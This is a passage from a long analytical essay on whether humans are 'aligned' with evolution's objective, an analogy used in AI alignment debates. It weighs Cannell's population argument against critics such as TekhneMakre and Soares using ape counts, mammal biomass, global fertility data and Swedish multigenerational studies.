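
He concludes that evolution solved alignment "in the only sense that actually matters". He thinks Soares focuses on one detail of evolution's design, that people don't consciously pursue IGF, and ignores how successful humans have been as a species.

The fourth step in Cannell's *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* concerns distribution shift. One commenter suggested that human drives are good proxies only in conditions like those of hunter-gatherers, and only while humans have limited power. Cannell answered that those conditions ended about 10,000 years ago and that the species has done far better since. On his account, the proxies have already kept working through one very large shift.

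He also defines failure narrowly. In the comments he wrote that a mismatch that doesn't end in extinction was never an alignment failure. He later counted near-extinction as failure too, but said that a future with only some millions of humans would still be a partial success. Gorillas also pass this test, as does nearly every other living species. His definition requires far less than the four orders of magnitude, which matter because they suggest that humans passed by a wide margin.

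### Humans and the other great apes

The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the human population at 8.2 billion in July 2026. The United Nations (2024) put the world at that number two years earlier, but the difference is too small to matter here. 8.2 billion divided by 10,000 is 820,000, so Cannell's figure is right if a typical great ape species has fewer than 820,000 members.

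Nobody has an exact count of wild apes. Biologists usually estimate ape numbers by counting nests. *Ape Population Abundance Estimates* groups the surveyed forests, parks and logging concessions by population range, such as 1,001–5,000 apes. Adding up the upper limits of these ranges gives a rough maximum for the number of apes in the surveyed places.

| | Rough number | People per animal |
|---|---|---|
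| Eastern gorillas | 5,800–11,500 | 700,000–1.4 million |
| Bonobos | up to 48,000 | at least 170,000 |
| Eastern chimpanzees (one of four subspecies) | up to 71,000 | at least 115,000 |
| Western lowland gorillas | up to 370,000 | at least 22,000 |

The sums for the last three rows are inflated because they count some areas twice and a few of the gorilla surveys include chimpanzees, but they also omit apes in places where nobody has estimated their numbers. Over a quarter of the gorilla total comes from one logging concession in the Republic of Congo, which holds between 50,001 and 100,000 animals. The gap would fall below four orders of magnitude only if western lowland gorillas were more than twice as numerous as estimated in the table.

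The figures for orangutans all come from models instead of field surveys, and good totals for all chimpanzees are hard to find. But according to CITES, which regulates trade in endangered species, every great ape species is Endangered or Critically Endangered, so any of them is very unlikely to number close to 820,000. Cannell's figure holds, and for some species it understates the gap by a factor of a hundred.

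The comparison somewhat overstates human success, because humans are a large part of the reason apes are rare. Gorilla Journal's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* lists habitat loss, poaching, illegal trade and disease as the main threats, and apes breed too slowly to make up the losses. Each ape killed raises the ratio of humans to apes without adding any humans. Protection can help ape populations recover. Senckenberg, a German natural history museum, reports that mountain gorillas have increased from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000. Still, if every ape species were ten times as numerous, there would be over 2,000 people for each western lowland gorilla and at least 70,000 for each eastern gorilla.

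A more serious complication is that the gap is recent. *Sounding the Alarm* puts the human population 2,000 years ago at about 200 million and says it has doubled since about 1970. At 200 million, humans would have scored above 10,000 only if a typical ape species had fewer than 20,000 members, and apes were presumably more common then. People then wanted much the same things as people do now, but they could grow less food and keep fewer of their children alive.

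Cannell can point out that the same drives, backed by far more power, produced far more people, and TekhneMakre can answer that the added power caused the growth. But parents badly wanted their children to live, which is about as close as human wishes get to a wish for fitness, so the growth was not a side effect of people pursuing unrelated goals.

### Weighing the mammals

In a head count, a mouse counts as much as a whale. One commenter on Cannell's essay proposed total body mass, which ecologists call biomass, as a better approximation to evolutionary success. Several groups have estimated the biomass of mammals.

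In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo published a rough inventory of all life on Earth. They compared the total mass of today's large land mammals, including humans and livestock, with an earlier estimate of the total before the ice age extinctions. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* recounts their conclusion that humans had raised the total about 4.5-fold, to 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon. They also warned that nobody can estimate the prehistoric figure accurately, but much of the later publicity left this out. If the prehistoric total was larger than they assumed, the increase was smaller.

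Living bodies are mostly water, so they weigh about six times as much as the carbon in them, according to a forum summary of *The global biomass of wild mammals*. At that ratio, the 2018 figure comes to about one billion tonnes of live animals.

*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2023) estimates that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and humans about 390 million, or just under 50 kilograms per person. Wild marine mammals weigh about 40 million tonnes, though the figure could be from 20 to 80 million, and wild land mammals weigh only about 20 million. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* reports that dogs alone weigh 21 million tonnes.

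The estimates for wild animals are much less certain than those for humans. Greenspoon and colleagues used expert assessments for well-studied species and models for the others, as Our World in Data explains. Santini and colleagues proposed starting from local measurements of population density instead. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) repeated that calculation and got a total mass of 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, with about 85% of it in ten of them. They consider the implied population sizes unreasonably high. But even if Santini's group were right, humans would outweigh those 158 species seven times over, so the dispute hardly affects the argument about human success.

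In 2025 Greenspoon and colleagues extended the estimates back to 1850. The Weizmann Institute, where they work, reports that human biomass has since grown by roughly 700% and that of domesticated animals by 400%, while that of wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, a drop of 70%. Scimex's *Humanity is moving more over Earth than all wild land animals combined* describes the decline only as "more than half", and Nature Asia (2025) gives 70% as the decline for marine mammals alone and advises caution about nineteenth-century data. Wild mammals' share of all mammal biomass fell from around half in 1850 to about 5% in 2020, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025).

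Biomass also rises when people get heavier, even if their number doesn't grow. A heavier person passes on no more heritable traits than a lighter one, so head count is the better measure for Cannell's purpose.

### Whether humans are the most successful large species

Humans look most successful when species are compared by number of individuals. Rodents and bats make up over 90% of individual mammals, but no large wild mammal comes close to humans in number. Humans must also outnumber cattle several times over, because the two species have similar total mass and a cow weighs several times as much as a person.

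Humans make up 36% of all mammal biomass, second to cattle at 38%, according to Our World in Data. All wild mammals, on land and in the sea, make up 5%.

Few large animals have a geographic range as wide as that of humans. *The Macroecology of Sustainability* describes how humans spread from Africa across the world in the last 50,000 years. This spread depended on culture as much as on biology. For example, people can live in the Arctic because they make clothes. In industrial societies, energy use per person has risen to over 10,000 watts, compared with the roughly 120 watts that a human body needs.

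Duration is the one measure on which humans have not yet done well. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a typical mammal species lasts one to two million years, and *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of humans, lasted over 1.6 million. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. Cannell concedes that humans are very recent in geological terms, but he thinks their success may be growing faster than any earlier species' did.

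How much this weakness matters depends on whether success means how long a species survives or how many years its members live in total. It's much too early to judge humans on survival. To compare total years lived, suppose an ape species has 100,000 members at any time and lasts 1.6 million years. Its members live 160 billion years in total, which eight billion humans live in two decades. If copies of genes count equally whenever they exist, humans could die out tomorrow and still be far ahead of every other ape.

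TekhneMakre calls the human boom temporary, because people say openly that they want things other than more copies of their DNA, and will have more and more power to get them. Cannell, who counts only what has happened so far, objects that calling it temporary assumes the disaster under dispute. TekhneMakre replies that people are already saying what they want, which is also an observed fact and is evidence about what they will do. That seems fair, but it concerns the future of the species and doesn't reduce the present count.

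### What cattle show about abundance

Abundance by itself doesn't show that an animal's goals fit evolution's objective. The world has over 400 million tonnes of cattle because people like beef and milk, not because cattle want to graze, mate and stay with the herd. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, had similar wants and died out in the seventeenth century. If people lost their taste for beef and milk, the number of cattle would fall within a few years, even if cattle still wanted the same things.

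So a species can become abundant because it is useful to another species, and its abundance is then weak evidence about its own goals. The commenter who proposed body mass as a measure made an exception for cattle because people deliberately breed them. That exception is reasonable, but it changes the test from how many members a species has to how many it has because of its own actions.

Humans pass this stricter test, because no other species farmed them and they drained the marshes and developed the vaccines themselves. Cannell's fourth step, about brains reshaping the world, therefore supports his argument more than the head count does. It also raises a question that the head count cannot settle: how much of the growth came from people wanting descendants, and how much was a by-product of wanting to be rich, safe and well fed?

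### Whether Cannell chose the score after seeing the result

TekhneMakre's sharpest complaint is that if someone can run a large search, pick out an extreme feature of the result and then claim the search was for that feature, no search can ever miss its target. Suppose a farmer bred cows for milk for fifty years and ended up with cows that had enormous horns but gave little milk. The breeding programme would have failed, even if someone later claimed that its goal was horns.

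In the dialogue, TekhneMakre separates two processes that are both called evolution. "General Evolution" is the tendency of anything that copies itself well, such as a gene, a species or a catchy idea, to become common. A "Lineage Evolution" is the particular history that produced one species. TekhneMakre thinks nearly all the selection that shaped human brains happened within the lineage, where the standard was relative success, even though humanity's large population may make it look well aligned with General Evolution.

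Cannell thinks the distinction makes no difference. He argues that most innovation in large corporations comes from internal competition, yet the corporations still pursue profit. The comparison works only if the internal competition rewards what is good for the whole company. Competition within a species often doesn't reward what is good for the species, and is then more like managers winning promotion by sabotaging each other. For example, a gene variant can help its carriers while making everyone less fertile.

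Another commenter defended Cannell by pointing out that some species have always left more descendants than others, and that the ancestor of all mammals left a great many descendant species. Success at the species level is therefore an old part of evolution rather than a measure invented to make humans look good, which answers the charge that the score is arbitrary. It doesn't show that selection between species had much influence on how human brains evolved.

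Cannell himself replied by challenging his critics to name any sensible version of evolution's objective on which humans do badly. Relative frequency, TekhneMakre's standard, can't meet this challenge. The shares of all the variants of a gene within a species always add up to 100%, so only variants and their carriers can gain or lose, not the species as a whole. That standard therefore can't rate humanity as a success or a failure, and one has to look at individuals instead.

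Another commenter pointed out that the past fits many objectives equally well, including selection for copies of DNA in physical cells and selection for copies in any medium, such as accurate computer simulations. The choice between these two makes no difference for the present population, but if people one day moved their minds onto computers, they would score zero on the first and might score very high on the second. Cannell leans towards the second because he thinks the information in DNA matters more than the molecule.

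### Better than apes, or as good as possible

Suppose a woman inherits ten million dollars, invests it badly, and has eleven million after thirty years. She is much richer than her neighbours, who inherited nothing, but she has wasted most of her opportunity. Critics of Cannell see humanity in a similar position. Gorillas can't plant crops or vaccinate their young, so comparing humans with them is little help in judging how well humans have used such abilities.

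One commenter guessed that even a future that goes well for humans would reach only about 1% of the maximum by evolution's standard. Cannell did not dispute the guess but argued that 1% is not a failure. He wrote that the most wealth anyone could have might be 100 trillion dollars, but nobody calls a person with 100 billion, a tenth of a percent of that, a failure at being rich. He added that the usual warning about AI is that it will kill everyone, not that it will deny humanity 99% of some ideal future.

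The disagreement is partly about whether to compare today's mismatch with a worse case or a better one. Another participant observed that the mismatch would be far worse if nobody cared about their biological children or kin, and far smaller if men paid their life savings to donate sperm. That participant doubted that evolution is a useful guide to AI at all, but agreed that humans today are clearly doing better than a catastrophic failure to achieve IGF.

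Cannell's low bar is the right one for judging whether the mismatch ruined humanity by evolution's standard, and so far it has not. But Soares made a different claim, that humans did not come to pursue the objective that shaped them, and humans' success relative to gorillas does not count against that claim. A large population also doesn't show that people are having as many children as they could, especially with birth rates falling across much of the world.

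### A sample of one

Even a clear success would be only one case, and not a randomly chosen one. A species whose intelligence led it to stop reproducing would have no members left to ask whether it had succeeded. Whether this happens to one in ten intelligent species or nine in ten, every species that asks the question will have survived long enough to ask it.

This problem also applies to the size of the human population. A species needs only a few thousand members to ask the question, far fewer than the eight billion humans alive, but larger populations contain more people who ask it. Imagine ten intelligent species on different planets, nine with a million members each and one with eight billion. About 99.9% of all the individuals who wonder how their species is doing belong to the successful one, and they would be wrong to conclude that success is typical.

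Cannell anticipated this objection. He grants that humans would not be here if such failures had been too common in their own line. But he argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we should find remains of other species that failed this way, such as ruined cities built by the ancestors of elephants, traces of a lost whale civilization, or signs of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly vanished. As far as he knows, there are no such remains.

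A commenter replied that the missing ruins have at least three explanations:

- Intelligent species seldom become misaligned with evolution.
- They often do, but intelligence itself is so rare that no earlier species on Earth got that far.
- Intelligence usually carries a species beyond biology altogether, so there is only ever one such transition, and humans are going through it.

The commenter favoured a mixture of the last two. The second explanation alone undoes most of Cannell's inference, because the number of failures depends on the number of attempts. If ten earlier species had developed technology and each had a 50% chance of dying out from lack of interest in children, the chance that none did would be about one in a thousand. Finding no ruins would then be strong evidence that the chance of failure is lower than 50%. If no earlier species developed technology, there would be no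 ruins even if the chance of failure were 99%.

The record also gives some reason to think that there were no earlier attempts. Earth has neither ruins of failed civilizations nor surviving older ones. If several species had developed technology before humans and most had flourished, as Cannell's view would suggest, their descendants ought to be obvious. Perhaps those species would have left no room for humans to evolve, in which case humans could only find themselves on a planet where all earlier attempts failed or where there were none. The simplest explanation for the absence of both ruins and survivors is that humans were the first. If so, the missing ruins are almost no evidence about how often intelligent species fail.

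### Whether a stronger drive to reproduce would have meant fewer people

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* questions an assumption both sides have made so far, that people who cared more about having children would have produced a larger population. The drives that look misaligned, such as curiosity and ambition, may be the ones that led to industrial civilization, which in turn led to the population explosion. A species much more devoted to reproduction might have been too occupied with raising children to invent the steam engine.

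One reader found this wholly unconvincing and doubted that anyone could define the claim, let alone test it. The reader added that the number of babies people have now is easy to measure, and that it is much better than chance but much worse than the best possible.

The author conceded that this was the essay's most speculative argument but defended it. Evolution could easily have given humans a higher sex drive or a greater obsession with babies, but it didn't. This suggests a trade-off: people with a somewhat weaker drive had more time for other things, such as maintaining a community and studying their surroundings, and more of their children survived as a result. The author thinks a stronger drive to reproduce in the distant past would have led to fewer humans in 2026.

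The idea is easier to define than the reader suggested. We can imagine the same species with one drive made stronger at a given date and ask how many people would be alive at a later date. The answer is hard to measure because we have no second Earth to test it on. The trade-off plausibly explains why human drives were good enough for hunter-gatherers. It can't explain the industrial population boom in the same way, because selection has no foresight and could not have limited the desire for children in order to produce steam engines thousands of years later. If weaker reproductive drives did help bring about industry, that was luck by evolution's standard.

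The comparison also depends on the date. If a stronger drive had delayed industrialization by 300 years, there would probably be far fewer people in 2026, but there might be as many or more in 2326. The argument also gives no reason to expect the same effect today. Farming, vaccines and factories already exist, so if people suddenly wanted twice as many children, the population would almost certainly grow faster for at least a generation or two.

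## Birth records: whether people have as many descendants as they could

In almost every country, women now have fewer children than their grandmothers did. The world's population is still growing, so this decline has not yet changed the result of the abundance test, but it matters a lot for the individual fitness test. People pass that test if they leave as many descendants and kin as their circumstances allow, and it has seldom been easier to keep children alive.

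### World fertility in 2026

The standard figures come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the current edition. *Global population to peak this century*, a summary from IISD, a sustainable development institute, gives the world's total fertility rate as 2.3 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. The UN projects a rate of 2.23 for 2026.

In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate that the true figure for 2026 is at most 2.19. Replacement fertility is about 2.1 in rich countries, but they put it at about 2.2 worldwide, because more children die in poor countries and some countries have an unusual ratio of boys to girls at birth. If they are right, humanity has probably fallen below replacement for the first time.

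Nobody can be sure of the year in which global fertility falls below replacement. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news summary of the paper, notes that the estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child per woman, which may be less than the error in the statistics. Fernández-Villaverde himself dates the crossing to 2025 in *The Luxury of Children* (2026).

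The lower estimate is based mainly on newer birth statistics, which show fewer births in Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines than the UN had projected. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports a shortfall of about 1.65 million births, or 9.3%, across 37 countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also suspect that the estimates for some African countries are too high.

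The forecasts for the coming decades differ much more. The UN's central projection has the population peaking at 10.29 billion in 2084, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, close to the UN's "low" scenario of 8.95 billion in 2053. The difference of 0.04 children per woman today is too small to explain a gap of 1.3 billion people. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about the future, and their effect compounds because fewer births also mean fewer potential parents in the next generation.

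Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick assume that the present decline will continue. They fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories and found that 219 had their own downward trend, with no sign of levelling off in any. The UN's model predicts more of a recovery where fertility is already very low. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares the UN's model with two others and finds that it predicts larger rebounds than either.

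Most past rebounds in fertility have not lasted. By 2006, fertility had fallen below 1.5 children per woman in 55 countries and territories. It later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but 32 of those 40 have since dropped back below 1.5. Much of the rise came from the timing of births. While women are postponing births, the annual rate understates how many children they will eventually have, and it recovers when they stop. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, avoid this problem by counting the children that women born in the same years had over their whole lives. Where that number has fallen low, it has not recovered. This favours the forecast of an earlier and lower peak, although a change in which families have the most children could still make both forecasts wrong.

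The population will keep growing for decades on either forecast, because the people now having children belong to large generations. Even the lower forecast peaks above today's 8.2 billion.

A low average fertility rate doesn't by itself mean that anyone has failed the individual fitness test, because selection compares people with one another. Thailand's fertility rate was 0.87 in 2025, so a Thai woman with two children has more than twice the average. A woman there who raised four children would exceed the average by far more than her great-grandmother could have with the same number, but few people take that opportunity.

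### Vining's puzzle

In 1986 the population researcher Daniel Vining observed that high-status families in modern societies did not turn their greater resources into more offspring (Liu and Lummaa, 2013). This is harder to explain than a low average number of children. If people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these once brought more descendants, those with the most of both should have the most children.

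Vining's observation also weakens Cannell's point that childless individuals prove little. In species where only a small fraction reproduce, the winners of the competition usually have many young, whereas the winners among modern humans often have no more children than anyone else.

In earlier societies, rich people usually had more children than poor people. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, a 2025 review, describes about 15,000 English men's wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the wealthiest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. *Natural Selection on Female Life-History Traits in Relation to Socio-Economic Class* reports that in pre-industrial populations, wives of rich men bore 7.4 children on average, of whom about 4.3 survived, while wives of poor men bore 4.6, of whom about 2 survived.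 This was partly because rich men married younger women, who were 23 on average, compared with 28 for the wives of poor men.

Wealth generally increases men's number of descendants more than women's, because a man can have children with several women at once. *Socioeconomic status determines sex-dependent survival of human offspring* followed people in a polygynous area of Ghana from 2002 to 2010. A man there must pay four cows for each marriage, so richer men can have more wives.

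| Expected lifetime number of children | Poor households | Rich households |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the Ghanaian area | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Women in the Ghanaian area | 2.7 | 3.1 |

After industrialization, the link between income and reproductive success generally turned from positive to negative. In a study of Chilean women past childbearing age, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, those of higher social position had fewer children. In the United States, women with higher incomes had fewer surviving children, no matter at what age researchers measured their income, according to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*. But in one group, white women, those with a higher net worth between about 25 and 35 ended up with more children. A high income often means long hours at work, while savings can pay for a house, so income and net worth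 may have different effects.

The modern picture is more favourable for men. *Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction*, a study of 23 nations, suggests that money still matters more for men's reproduction than for women's. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* reports that among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, those with higher scores on the military's cognitive tests had more children. Men with higher scores are usually wealthier, though the tests don't measure wealth directly.

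Vining's pattern may now be weakening for women too. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated among poorer and less educated women and in low- and middle-income countries. Colombia's fertility rate was 1.01 in 2025, and Iran's was 1.35. Thompson reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Tokyo now has a higher fertility rate than Mexico City, Bogotá or Santiago.

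This reversal does little to support the claim that people maximize their fitness. Suppose that poor couples in some country have one child each and rich couples have two. Richer couples would then have more children, as they did in pre-industrial England. But the rich couples could feed, house and vaccinate six children, and the wives of rich men in the pre-industrial study raised about four without modern medicine.

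### The case for small families

People can sometimes leave the most descendants by having fewer children than they could. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, imagines a "Darwinian demon" that reproduces at the maximum rate, and argues that it would not succeed in the real world. Parents have limited food, time and money, so each additional child leaves less for the others. Biologists call this the trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring, where "quality" means their ability to survive and reproduce.

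Suppose that in a poor village nine in ten children survive when their parents have two, but only half survive when their parents have three. The smaller families raise 1.8 children on average and the larger ones 1.5, so selection favours stopping at two. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found evidence of such a trade-off in three generations of Finnish families from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

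In a rich country nearly all children survive, even in large families, so the defence has to rest on something other than survival. Parents with two children can pay for better schooling and leave each child a larger inheritance. Those children may then marry more easily, have more children themselves, and pass on the advantage. If the advantage accumulates, the parents may have fewer grandchildren than their neighbours but more descendants a century later. On this view modern parents could pass the individual fitness test, and biologists who counted their children but not their later descendants would miss it.

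On the rival view, small families make children richer but don't lead to more descendants later. Hillard Kaplan, an anthropologist at the University of New Mexico, proposed that people evolved to pursue wealth and status, and to limit their families to get them, because wealth and status used to predict which children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, people have much more scope to compete for both, while almost everyone has enough to raise a family. In alignment terms, wealth and status are proxies that no longer predict fitness.

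### New Mexican men and their grandchildren

Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues tested the defence in 1995. A grant summary on Grantome describes a plan for structured interviews with 750 Anglo and Hispanic men over 50 in Albuquerque. The published analysis used a representative sample of 7,107 men who lived in the city between 1990 and 1993.

The researchers compared how many children and grandchildren each man had. Men with more children had more grandchildren. If having fewer children led to more grandchildren, the number of grandchildren should have peaked among men with a moderate number of children, but it did not. Men who had grown up in small families also did not have higher fitness than men from large ones. Children from large families did, however, get less education and earn less.

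However, grandchildren may be too early a generation to look at. If a family's advantage builds up slowly, it might raise the number of great-grandchildren without raising the number of grandchildren. The study also included only men.

### Swedish families over four generations

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed families for longer. They started with 14,192 births at the Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, then excluded people they could not trace and people who emigrated permanently before the age of 60. This left 13,672 men and women. They used Swedish registers to find nearly all of these people's descendants born by the end of 2009. By then, essentially all the children and grandchildren had been born, but many great-grandchildren had not, and the first great-great-grandchildren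 had only recently been born.

The parents of the people born in 1915–29 had 3.2 children on average. Those people had 1.7, and their children had 1.8, so the study covers the change to small families.

The researchers measured each generation's socioeconomic success by school marks, university entry and family income, and its reproductive success by survival to 16, marriage before 40 and number of children. They adjusted for birthweight, the mother's age and marital status, and several other characteristics.

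Small families helped with socioeconomic success. People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher, and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, than people from families of seven or more. The difference in university entry was larger, at 0.96 on a comparable scale. The advantages were greatest in families that already had high status. Most of the advantages persisted among the original parents' grandchildren and great-grandchildren, though they generally became weaker.

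Neither low fertility nor high status predicted greater reproductive success in later generations. The number of children a person had strongly predicted their long-term fitness.

The measure of long-term fitness accounts for descendants who were still young in 2009. The researchers estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied each estimate by relatedness, which is one half for a child, one quarter for a grandchild and so on, and added the results. Suppose a woman born in 1920 has three living grandchildren, each expected to have one more child. The grandchildren add 3 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.75 to her score. Her own children are too old to have more children, so they add nothing directly.

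The result is strong evidence against the defence, at least for Sweden. But the study was observational, so healthier people may have had both more children and more fertile descendants. Sweden's welfare state also makes it easier for poor people to marry and raise families, so status might matter more elsewhere.

A longer-term version of the defence is also hard to rule out. James Boone and Karen Kessler suggested in 1999 that high status might help people leave descendants mainly in rare disasters, when poor families die and rich ones survive. Sweden had no famine or invasion between 1915 and 2009, so its records can't test this. But the idea works only if disasters are frequent and selective enough to make up for the children that high-status families forgo in every generation without one.

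The Swedish measure also leaves out help to relatives, which inclusive fitness counts. By Hamilton's rule, a woman who has two fewer children would have to help her siblings have four extra children to make up for it. Some women may do this, but it can't be the general explanation for small families in Sweden, because most people's siblings also have only one or two children.

Lawson, Makoli and Goodman (2013), in *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success*, describe the same disadvantage in schooling and income for people with many siblings. They studied the same Swedish families as the original study, so their work extends it but is not an independent replication. Morosow and Kolk (2019), in *How Does Birth Order and Number of Siblings Affect Fertility?*, used a much larger set of Swedish records, covering 1,472,813 people. They compared siblings within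 families and found that being born later reduced the number of children a person had. A large family may therefore lose a little of its advantage in the next generation.

Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, agree that limiting fertility was maladaptive in the Swedish data. They warn against assuming that this holds everywhere, and cite work by the anthropologist Robert Lynch on another industrialized population where high fertility may reduce later fitness.

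### How large a later advantage would have to be

The defence is hard to sustain in a population where nearly every child survives. If a person and all their descendants have two children each, that person will have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 great-great-grandchildren. With three children each, the total is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, about five times as many. Greater wealth does not close this gap if the richer descendants still have only two children each.

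The defence is stronger if only the first generation differs. Suppose one woman has two children and another has three, and all later descendants of both have two. The first woman has 16 great-great-grandchildren and the second has 24. To catch up, the first woman's descendants would need to have about 2.29 children each instead of 2, or about 14.5% more, in each of the three later generations. Alternatively, her children could have three each and later generations could have two.

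An advantage of 14.5% is possible, since rich men in pre-industrial England had a far larger one. But when nearly all children already live to adulthood, better survival can add almost nothing, so the advantage would have to come from more births. The Swedish families showed no such advantage in births.

The age at which people have children also affects their fitness. Stulp and colleagues cite an analysis in which a well-timed birth in a growing population could raise fitness more than additional children. Suppose everyone in two families has three children, but one family has them at 25 and the other at 35. After 175 years, the first family has reached its seventh generation, with 2,187 members, and the second has reached only its fifth, with 243. Someone who postpones children to finish a degree can therefore have fewer descendants by a given date even if they have just as many children,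 though this penalty disappears in a shrinking population.

### Why people have fewer children

Evolutionary psychologists usually argue that the environment has changed, so the drives people inherited no longer lead to large families. Stulp and colleagues object that researchers often assume this mismatch instead of testing it. New surroundings can leave fitness unharmed, so researchers have to measure births to find out. The Swedish study did, and its results support the mismatch. But the mismatch is too general to explain why Thailand's fertility fell below Europe's.

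Cultural transmission can explain more of the timing. People learn from others how many children are normal and what a good life looks like. A gene for wanting few children tends not to spread because its carriers leave few copies, but a childless teacher can pass the same preference on to hundreds of pupils.

Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, found that later fertility declines were much faster than earlier ones and increasingly began at very different income levels. Copying would produce both patterns, whereas a decline driven by income alone should have started at similar incomes everywhere. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, also emphasize norms. They argue that parenthood has become less central to the lives of successive generations, as norms about work, parenting and gender changed and people found more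 to do with their time and money. Such accounts are weak in that a change in norms can explain almost any change in births after the fact. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that they arrive at norms "more by elimination than by conviction".

Their own conjecture combines cultural and economic causes. They think smartphones speed up the decline more than cause it, and that rising house prices have an ambiguous effect because they make owners richer and renters poorer. They suggest that modernity, with its large organizations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because nobody can have half a child, small changes in these pressures can have large effects. If a hundred women have 180 children between them, and half of the women decide to have one fewer, the average drops from 1.8 to 1.3.

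Childlessness is already an important part of the decline in some countries. In Japan, the share of men without children rose from 14.3% of those born in 1943–1947 to 39.9% of those born in 1971–1975, according to *Salaries, degrees, and babies*. Among women it rose from 11.6% to 27.6%.

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) give the most detailed account of rising costs. As wages came to depend more on education, parents gained more by investing heavily in each child. Falling child mortality made that investment safer, and consumer goods gave people other uses for their money. Later, new technology raised the rewards of schooling and paid work for women as well as men, so time at home with children cost more in lost earnings. Singapore's experience suggests that money alone won't easily reverse the fall in fertility. Its government has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood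 incentives for the 2026 financial year, according to Aris, but fertility fell to a record low of 0.87 children per woman in 2025.

The individual fitness test allows for circumstances, but the rising cost of children does not mean that people are having as many as they can afford. Most of the new expense comes from raising a child who can compete for degrees and good jobs, and a child needs neither to grow up and have children. In Swedish families with seven or more children, the children got lower school marks and were less likely to go to university, but the families did not end up with fewer descendants.

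## Human motives: whether people want to spread their genes

The motive test depends only on whether people want to spread their genes. Birth records can't show this, because they show how many children people have, not how many they want or why. A couple may have fewer children than they want, or may have children they didn't plan.

### Many specific drives

Tooby and Cosmides gave the best-known argument that people don't want to spread their genes. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they describe the mind as a large collection of adaptations, each of which solved a particular problem for human ancestors, such as learning a language or getting help from one's parents. Some of these adaptations pursue goals such as staying warm or protecting one's baby. Tooby and Cosmides are sure that none has fitness as its goal, and they suspect that no computational system could.

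Suppose Susan salts her eggs. Someone who thinks that people maximize fitness would ask how this helps her leave more descendants. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt. They would also ask how that liking matched the body's need for salt, and how easy salt was to find, in the Pleistocene, when most human evolution took place. The answers explain Susan's behaviour whether or not the salt does her any good today.

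The two approaches are easiest to tell apart when a behaviour has no benefit. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) discusses such a case. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene variant, so selection favoured people who avoided sex with relatives. Early humans could not test for relatedness, but children who grew up together were usually related. People therefore seem to have evolved a mechanism, named after the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, that dampens sexual interest between people who lived closely together as young children. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups and later showed little sexual interest in one another. They presumably knew they were not siblings, and people who wanted to maximize their fitness would have used that knowledge, but it made little difference to how they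 felt.

Robin Dunbar took a different view. In 1988 he suggested that social behaviour might vary within a species because animals apply one underlying rule, such as raising as many offspring to maturity as possible, in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides accept such rules as aids to researchers' thinking, but not as descriptions of what goes on in an animal's head. If people followed Dunbar's rule, those with more resources would also raise more children, but in industrial societies they often haven't.

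One critic compared the phrase "adaptation-executer" to calling a chess program an instruction-executer. The program does execute instructions, but that is how it plays to win, so both descriptions can be true. The difference between them shows when the rules change. A program built for ordinary chess will go on protecting its queen in a version where the first player to lose all their pieces wins. Similarly, people who grew up together in a kibbutz went on avoiding one another as sexual partners when there was no longer a genetic reason to.

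### Sweetness without sugar

A liking for sweetness used to raise fitness because sweet food contained sugar, sugar supplied energy, and people with more energy survived and had more children. Chocolate still supplies energy, but the extra energy doesn't help people who already eat too much to survive or have more children. Sucralose, the sweetener in Yudkowsky and Soares's leading example, tastes sweet but supplies practically no energy. People still enjoy both, and they enjoy sucralose just as much when they know it has no calories.

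According to the LessWrong Wiki, if taste were aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Real tastes don't adjust this way.

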